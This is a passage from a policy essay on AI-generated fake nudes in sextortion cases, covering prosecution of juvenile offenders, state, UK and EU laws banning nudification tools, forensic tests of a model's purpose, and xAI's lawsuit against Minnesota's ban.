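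In 2024, NCMEC's software alerted staff to an average of over 1,400 reports a day that appeared to involve a child at imminent risk. In 2025, NCMEC identified about 145 reports a day as urgent. The years differ and the definitions may too, but the figures suggest that staff have to search through many alerts to find the most dangerous cases. Local police then have to act on the reports they receive, along with their other work.

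Generated images add to this workload. The concurring opinion that law.co reproduces cites NCMEC's warning that pictures of children who don't exist take up police resources and make it harder to identify real victims. Offenders can also make a picture of real abuse look computer-generated. Doubt about whether the child is real causes fewer problems in sextortion cases, because the victim or a parent has often come forward and can say who is in the picture. But the same investigators may also have to search for children who don't exist, which leaves them less time to trace blackmailers.

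More arrests might not deter many newcomers. The Daily Sitka Sentinel story reports that more than 90% of Nigerian workers don't have stable, formal jobs, and that many scammers see fraud as a temporary way to make a living. A small chance of a 20-year sentence may not worry a student who sees friends earning money this way. Arresting someone who trains and organizes others would probably prevent more cases than arresting one beginner. Investigators could look for these organizers by checking whether several cases share a script, a money mule or a payment account.

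### When a classmate made the fake

A blackmailer who is a classmate is much easier to find, so the harder question is what to do with him. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no minimum age for offenders, but federal prosecutors rarely charge juveniles and usually leave such cases to the states. In England and Wales, children can be criminally responsible from the age of 10, though police can record an offense and decide that pursuing it isn't in the public interest.

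The Act's intent requirement matters more in these cases than in those involving strangers. Suppose a 16-year-old posts a convincing fake nude of a girl in his class and says he thought everyone would find it funny. Because she is a minor, a prosecutor has to prove that he intended to humiliate or harass her, or to arouse someone. If she were 18, it would be enough to prove that publishing the picture harmed her. A jury could easily conclude that he meant to humiliate her, but it is strange that the law makes the case harder to prove when the victim is a child.

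The best argument for prosecuting classmates is that a fake picture can do just as much harm when a teenager makes it. A school can suspend the boy who made it but may have no power to search his phone at home or make other pupils delete their copies. Police can seize devices and may discover other victims. If adults treat the fake as a prank, the girl in it may conclude that reporting it was pointless.

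On the other hand, a 14-year-old may not understand how serious the act is, and a conviction under a law written for adult abusers could damage the rest of his life and, in some states, put him on a sex offender register. Harsh penalties could also discourage reporting, since a friend might not tell a teacher about the picture if doing so could send someone to prison. A trial can also require the victim to describe the picture to more strangers.

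Much of the disagreement is about whether milder measures would stop the sharing just as well, and no study seems to have compared them. In 2024, a juvenile court in Badajoz, Spain, took a middle course by treating the harm as a crime without sending the offenders to prison. It gave 15 minors a year's probation for making and spreading AI-generated nudes of girls they knew, and ordered them to take classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

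A similar approach seems reasonable for a first offense if the child deletes the picture and helps find the copies. The case for prosecution is much stronger if the child demands something from the victim, continues after a warning, or makes fakes of many people. A victim who receives a demand may need protection before anyone else has seen the picture.

The law should also let a blackmailed child ask for help without fear of prosecution. Coffren's testimony includes a chat in which a blackmailer told a 16-year-old that he would go to jail. The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts people who possess or publish intimate pictures of themselves, but federal CSAM law has no such exemption for minors. A prosecutor has little reason to charge a child who was tricked into sending a nude, and Congress could remove the remaining doubt by adding one. Until then, police and schools can tell children clearly that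 they won't get into trouble for reporting blackmail.

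## Can the law ban the tools?

Police catch few blackmailers, so some governments have banned tools that make fake nudes. A site sold for undressing people is easy to describe in a law, but general image editors and open-weight models are harder to cover because they have many lawful uses. Lawmakers have tried defining a banned tool by what its maker intended, by what it can do, and by whether its safeguards are good enough. The broadest of these laws, Minnesota's, has been on hold since October 2, when a federal appeals court temporarily blocked it at xAI's request.

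### Bans based on what a tool is for

In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute a "CSA image generator" (CSA means child sexual abuse). Mai and colleagues explain that this covers programs and services made with the intention of creating child sexual abuse material, not every program capable of it. The Act also creates an offense for generators of intimate images of adults.

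Two American states take a similar approach. Texas bans developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, and its law also covers NCII. Tennessee bans knowingly making, possessing or distributing tools designed to create CSAM. US federal law has no offense for providing such tools.

The word "sole" could weaken the Texas law. If a site undresses people in photos but also removes backgrounds, its operator can claim it has a second purpose. A jury may not believe that claim. Tennessee's wording doesn't seem to allow that argument.

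### Minnesota's ban on what a tool does

Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on August 1, 2026, applies regardless of the maker's purpose. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify an image. Nudifying means producing a picture that shows an intimate part not shown in the original picture of an identifiable person, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person. The law also bans advertising such a tool.

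The ban doesn't mention intent, knowledge or consent, and a company can't defend itself by showing that it had good filters. The main exception is for software that requires the user's "technical skill", which the law defines as substantial skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the output. This exempts a photo editor in which the user has to paint a nude body by hand, but not an app that only requires the user to upload a picture and press a button.

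The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. A blackmailed boy who finds out which service made the picture could therefore sue it, even if nobody identifies the blackmailer.

### The EU's test of purpose and safeguards

The European Union's ban began to apply on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, and Jarovsky quotes both. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter CSAM.

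A company that provides such a system breaks the ban in either of these situations:

1. Making such images is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse.

A person or business that uses the system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such images.

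Nudify sites couldn't satisfy point (ba) by adding a box for users to tick if they have permission, because the consent has to come from the person in the picture. Point (ba) may also matter for children, because it covers intimate parts whatever the purpose of the picture. The EU directive that defines CSAM covers a realistic image of a child's sexual organs only if it is for primarily sexual purposes, so a blackmailer could argue that it doesn't apply because he only wanted money.

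### Three products under each law

The table applies the laws to a site marketed for undressing photos, a general image editor with weak filters, and an open-weight model that someone combines with a separate add-on. No court seems to have ruled on any of these situations, so the entries are interpretations of the laws' wording.

| Product | Intent or design (England and Wales, Texas, Tennessee) | Function (Minnesota) | Purpose and safeguards (EU) |
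|---|---|---|---|
| Site sold for undressing photos | The operator, if a prosecutor proves what the site was for | The operator, if a user can make a realistic nude of an identifiable person without skill | The operator, because this is the site's intended purpose |
| General editor with weak filters | Probably nobody | The company, whenever a user succeeds without skill | The company, if a regulator can reproduce the result and show that the safeguards are inadequate |
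| Open-weight model and add-on | The add-on's maker, if they made it for abuse; probably not the model's developer | Unclear, because using the files may take technical skill | Whoever offers the combination as a working system; less clearly the developer of either file |

Even a site sold for undressing photos could escape a law that covers only tools for making CSAM. Such sites mostly advertise with pictures of women, which suggests that their operators intended them to make nudes of adults, even though they work just as well on a photograph of a 15-year-old. In England and Wales, prosecutors could instead use the offense for generators of intimate images. Tennessee's law doesn't seem to offer that alternative.

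Whether a law covers general tools such as face-swap apps depends heavily on its definition. None of the face-swap apps that failed Daffalla and colleagues' tests advertised nudity, so a law based on intent would probably not reach them without further evidence, such as the developer's messages. Minnesota's law would reach any of them that produced a convincing result. The EU ban could also reach them, because the researchers got the same result repeatedly and the apps had no working filter.

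Better filters protect a company more under the EU law than under Minnesota's. In the EU, the company can defend itself by showing that its safeguards are adequate and that it fixes reported failures. In Minnesota, it violates the law if even one user gets past the filter once. The company could argue that a user who spent hours doing so had used "technical skill", but a court might respond that the exception concerns software that always requires skill.

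Open-weight models are the hardest case because several people may each supply a part. One person publishes a general model, another publishes a LoRA, a website hosts both files, and a blackmailer combines them at home. Minnesota's ban on allowing downloads could apply to the website. Its operator would argue that installing and combining the files takes skill, but the law's test is whether controlling the output takes skill, and once the software is running, that may take only a click.

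The EU ban applies to AI systems, and a bare model file doesn't count as a system until someone adds other parts, such as an interface. If a developer releases a ready-to-use program, a second question is whether adding a LoRA is a "significant technical modification". The AI Act also excludes personal, non-professional activity from its rules for users. A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate at home is therefore probably outside the ban, so criminal law has to cover such cases.

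### Proving what a model is for

A law based on intent may also be hard to enforce. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the new generator offenses in England and Wales or the United States. They describe a case in which police seize a device with an image generator on it but find no prompts or pictures. Showing that the generator can make abuse images wouldn't prove that anyone intended it to, because general-purpose models can also make explicit pictures.

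Police can look for evidence outside the model, such as how its maker advertised it, where people shared it, and the names of files on a suspect's device. Prosecutors can probably prove intent this way against a commercial nudify site, since a business has to tell customers what it sells. Someone who keeps a private model doesn't have to tell anyone what it does.

Without that evidence, investigators would have to examine the model itself. A membership inference test estimates whether a developer trained a model on a particular picture. Suppose police compare a suspicious LoRA with 10,000 known abuse images, using a test that wrongly reports a match for 0.1% of pictures. They would expect about 10 false matches even if the LoRA had been trained on none of them. Mai and colleagues say that existing tests don't consistently achieve the very low error rates a court would need. The tests work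 better on small add-ons trained on few pictures, which include many abusive LoRAs.

Investigators also have to know which picture or person to look for. Even if they could show that a LoRA was trained on pictures of a particular girl, they might still have to show that its maker combined her likeness with nude images. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to do that.

Another approach is to measure a model's propensity, meaning how readily it produces abuse imagery compared with other pictures. A model would look specialized if it turned ordinary requests into sexual images, but not if users could get them only with great effort. Existing ways of measuring propensity are mostly for language models, and applying them directly to CSAM would require generating it, which only a few organizations are allowed to do. The screening methods that examine a LoRA without making an image could help,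 but they were built to recognize categories of content, not the maker's intentions.

The problem gets worse when each part is harmless on its own. A blackmailer could combine a general image editor with a LoRA that depicts a particular girl in ordinary clothes. Neither file is an abuse generator, but together they can produce a nude of her. Mai and colleagues say nobody can yet reliably measure how much each part contributes. If police find the resulting pictures, they can more easily charge the blackmailer for making them than for the tools.

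Prosecutors might also try to treat the model itself as an illegal image. Official guidance in both countries already treats data that someone can convert into an illegal image, such as a zip file, as equivalent to the image. But unlike a zip file, a model usually doesn't contain the exact picture. One study that Mai and colleagues cite recovered only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated training examples, or about 0.03%. The argument therefore looks weak for general models, though it may be stronger for a LoRA trained on a handful of pictures.

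Minnesota's law avoids most of these problems because an investigator only has to test the tool, for instance on a photograph of a consenting adult colleague. App stores would find the law harder to apply, because they would have to test thousands of apps.

### xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota

Minnesota's legislators passed a ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The governor signed it on May 7. xAI sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, and asked two days later for an emergency order to stop the law from taking effect on August 1. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on July 31 (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

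On September 4, Frank also refused to block the law during the lawsuit. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He also thought the public interest strongly favored the state. But he didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), he called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would examine them fully later.

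xAI appealed the same day. Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported. On October 2, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit granted the suspension he had refused, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was a single sentence and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

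As of early December, the appeals court doesn't seem to have decided the appeal. The October order suggests that the judges took xAI's case seriously, but it gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence of how they will rule. It is also unclear whether the order blocks the whole law. News reports say it does, but xAI had asked the trial court only to bar enforcement against xAI. If the order protects only xAI, Minnesota could still enforce the law against nudify sites.

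### Free speech and overbreadth

xAI argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too many lawful pictures. It objects that the law has no exceptions for consent, art or parody, and that it punishes a company that prohibits nudification and enforces that rule. At a hearing on August 19, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, said the state "would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves", according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. He suggested that Minnesota focus on consent and distribution, or protect companies that act in good faith.

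The definition of "intimate part" makes this objection stronger, because it includes the inner thigh and the breast. In a statement filed in the case on August 18, the US Justice Department gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office accepts that the law would apply if someone altered a picture of a fully clothed person to show them in a Speedo. It argues that this is also an injury, because the person never chose to appear that way.

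The state's main reply is that it regulates a tool rather than speech. It argues that xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, is a product that helps other people make pictures, so any free speech right belongs to the users. It adds that xAI can't represent those users in this case, because it bans them for nudifying people and has sued some of them.

The state also says people can still express the same ideas in other ways. They can make an obviously unrealistic parody, which the law doesn't cover, or create a realistic one by hand. Adults who want a nude picture of themselves can take one.

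One weakness of the tool argument is that Grok Imagine's legality depends on what the finished picture shows, which makes it hard to call the ban content-neutral. The reply about parody is also incomplete, because some satire depends on looking real and few people can make a realistic picture by hand.

However, xAI is challenging the law as a whole, which makes its case harder to win. It has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and the Constitution doesn't protect sexual images of real children. The state cites xAI's own 2026 figures of 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to NCMEC and 244 arrests. Some of those reports may concern attempts that xAI blocked, so they don't show how many illegal images Grok made. But xAI gave no comparable figure for the lawful pictures that the ban would prevent, and that comparison could decide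 the case.

The Justice Department didn't take a side on whether the judge should block the law, but most of its arguments favored xAI. It pointed out that federal law requires the offender to act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and covers pictures of adults only when they haven't consented. It also cited the Trump administration's preference for one national standard over "50 discordant state ones". Free-speech groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, thought some of the wording went too far (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*).

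Federal law is a poor substitute for a tool ban in sextortion cases because the blackmailer usually already has the picture by the time the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies. Minnesota argues more generally that the harm begins when someone creates the picture.

Minnesota could probably answer the strongest objections without giving up much protection for children. An exception for adults who consent to the edits would be safer than limiting the ban to photographs of minors, which would force companies to guess ages. A company could then allow these edits only after verifying that the user is an adult and is the person shown. The state could also narrow the list of intimate parts so that the ban doesn't cover swimwear edits.

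### Lawsuits by victims and cities

Victims can sue the company behind a tool even if the law doesn't ban the tool. Five children have brought a class action against xAI in California, alleging that people used Grok to turn the children's photographs into CSAM. Two families in Arkansas have sued over images of their daughters, who are under 15. According to Minnesota's brief, SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. None of these cases seems to have reached a judgment, but a company that expects such losses has a financial reason to improve its filters.

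Lawsuits work less well against anonymous nudify services, which may have no known address or assets. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites under existing laws. Some of the sites later went offline or blocked visitors from California. A city can therefore shut off individual sites without a new law, but many others were still running in 2026. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* notes that Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators of nudification tools, which may make such lawsuits easier to win.

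### Whether bans reduce access

Minnesota's law seems to have affected one large company. xAI told the court it would suspend features for users in the state to avoid fines, according to MPR News. The headline of eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* also reports a change. xAI could have restored the features after October 2. There also seem to be no figures on how many fewer images people made.

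Blocking nudification in only one state does little against foreign blackmailers. If a company blocks it only for users in Minnesota, a classmate of a boy in Minneapolis would lose access right away, but a man in Lagos could still use the tool on the boy's photograph. The Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology* reports that after the Grok scandal in January, Grok's makers promised to block edits that show real people in revealing clothing wherever such edits are illegal. That approach would leave the same gap. Minnesota's law does let residents sue companies located elsewhere, which gives companies some reason to remove the feature for everyone.

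The EU ban has a similar gap, since an operator can block European visitors and keep serving everyone else. Its fines may also be too small to deter the businesses that most need stopping. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and smaller companies face whichever is lower, as with the marking duty. A nudify operator with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000. In Minnesota, a single image could cost the same operator $500,000, if the state could find him and collect the money.

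The ban may have more effect through the companies that nudify services rely on. Hosting and payment firms sometimes hesitate to cut off a customer whose business might be legal, and the ban gives them a clearer reason to cut off such customers in Europe. It took effect this month, so there is no record of enforcement yet.

Researchers could soon measure the effect of both laws by comparing visits to nudify sites. For the Minnesota law, they could compare visits from Minnesota with visits from neighboring states during August and September, when the law was fully in force. For Europe, they could compare visits before and after December 2. Some users will hide their location, so the figures would overstate the drop. Researchers should also count visits to new sites and face-swap apps, because users may have moved to those.
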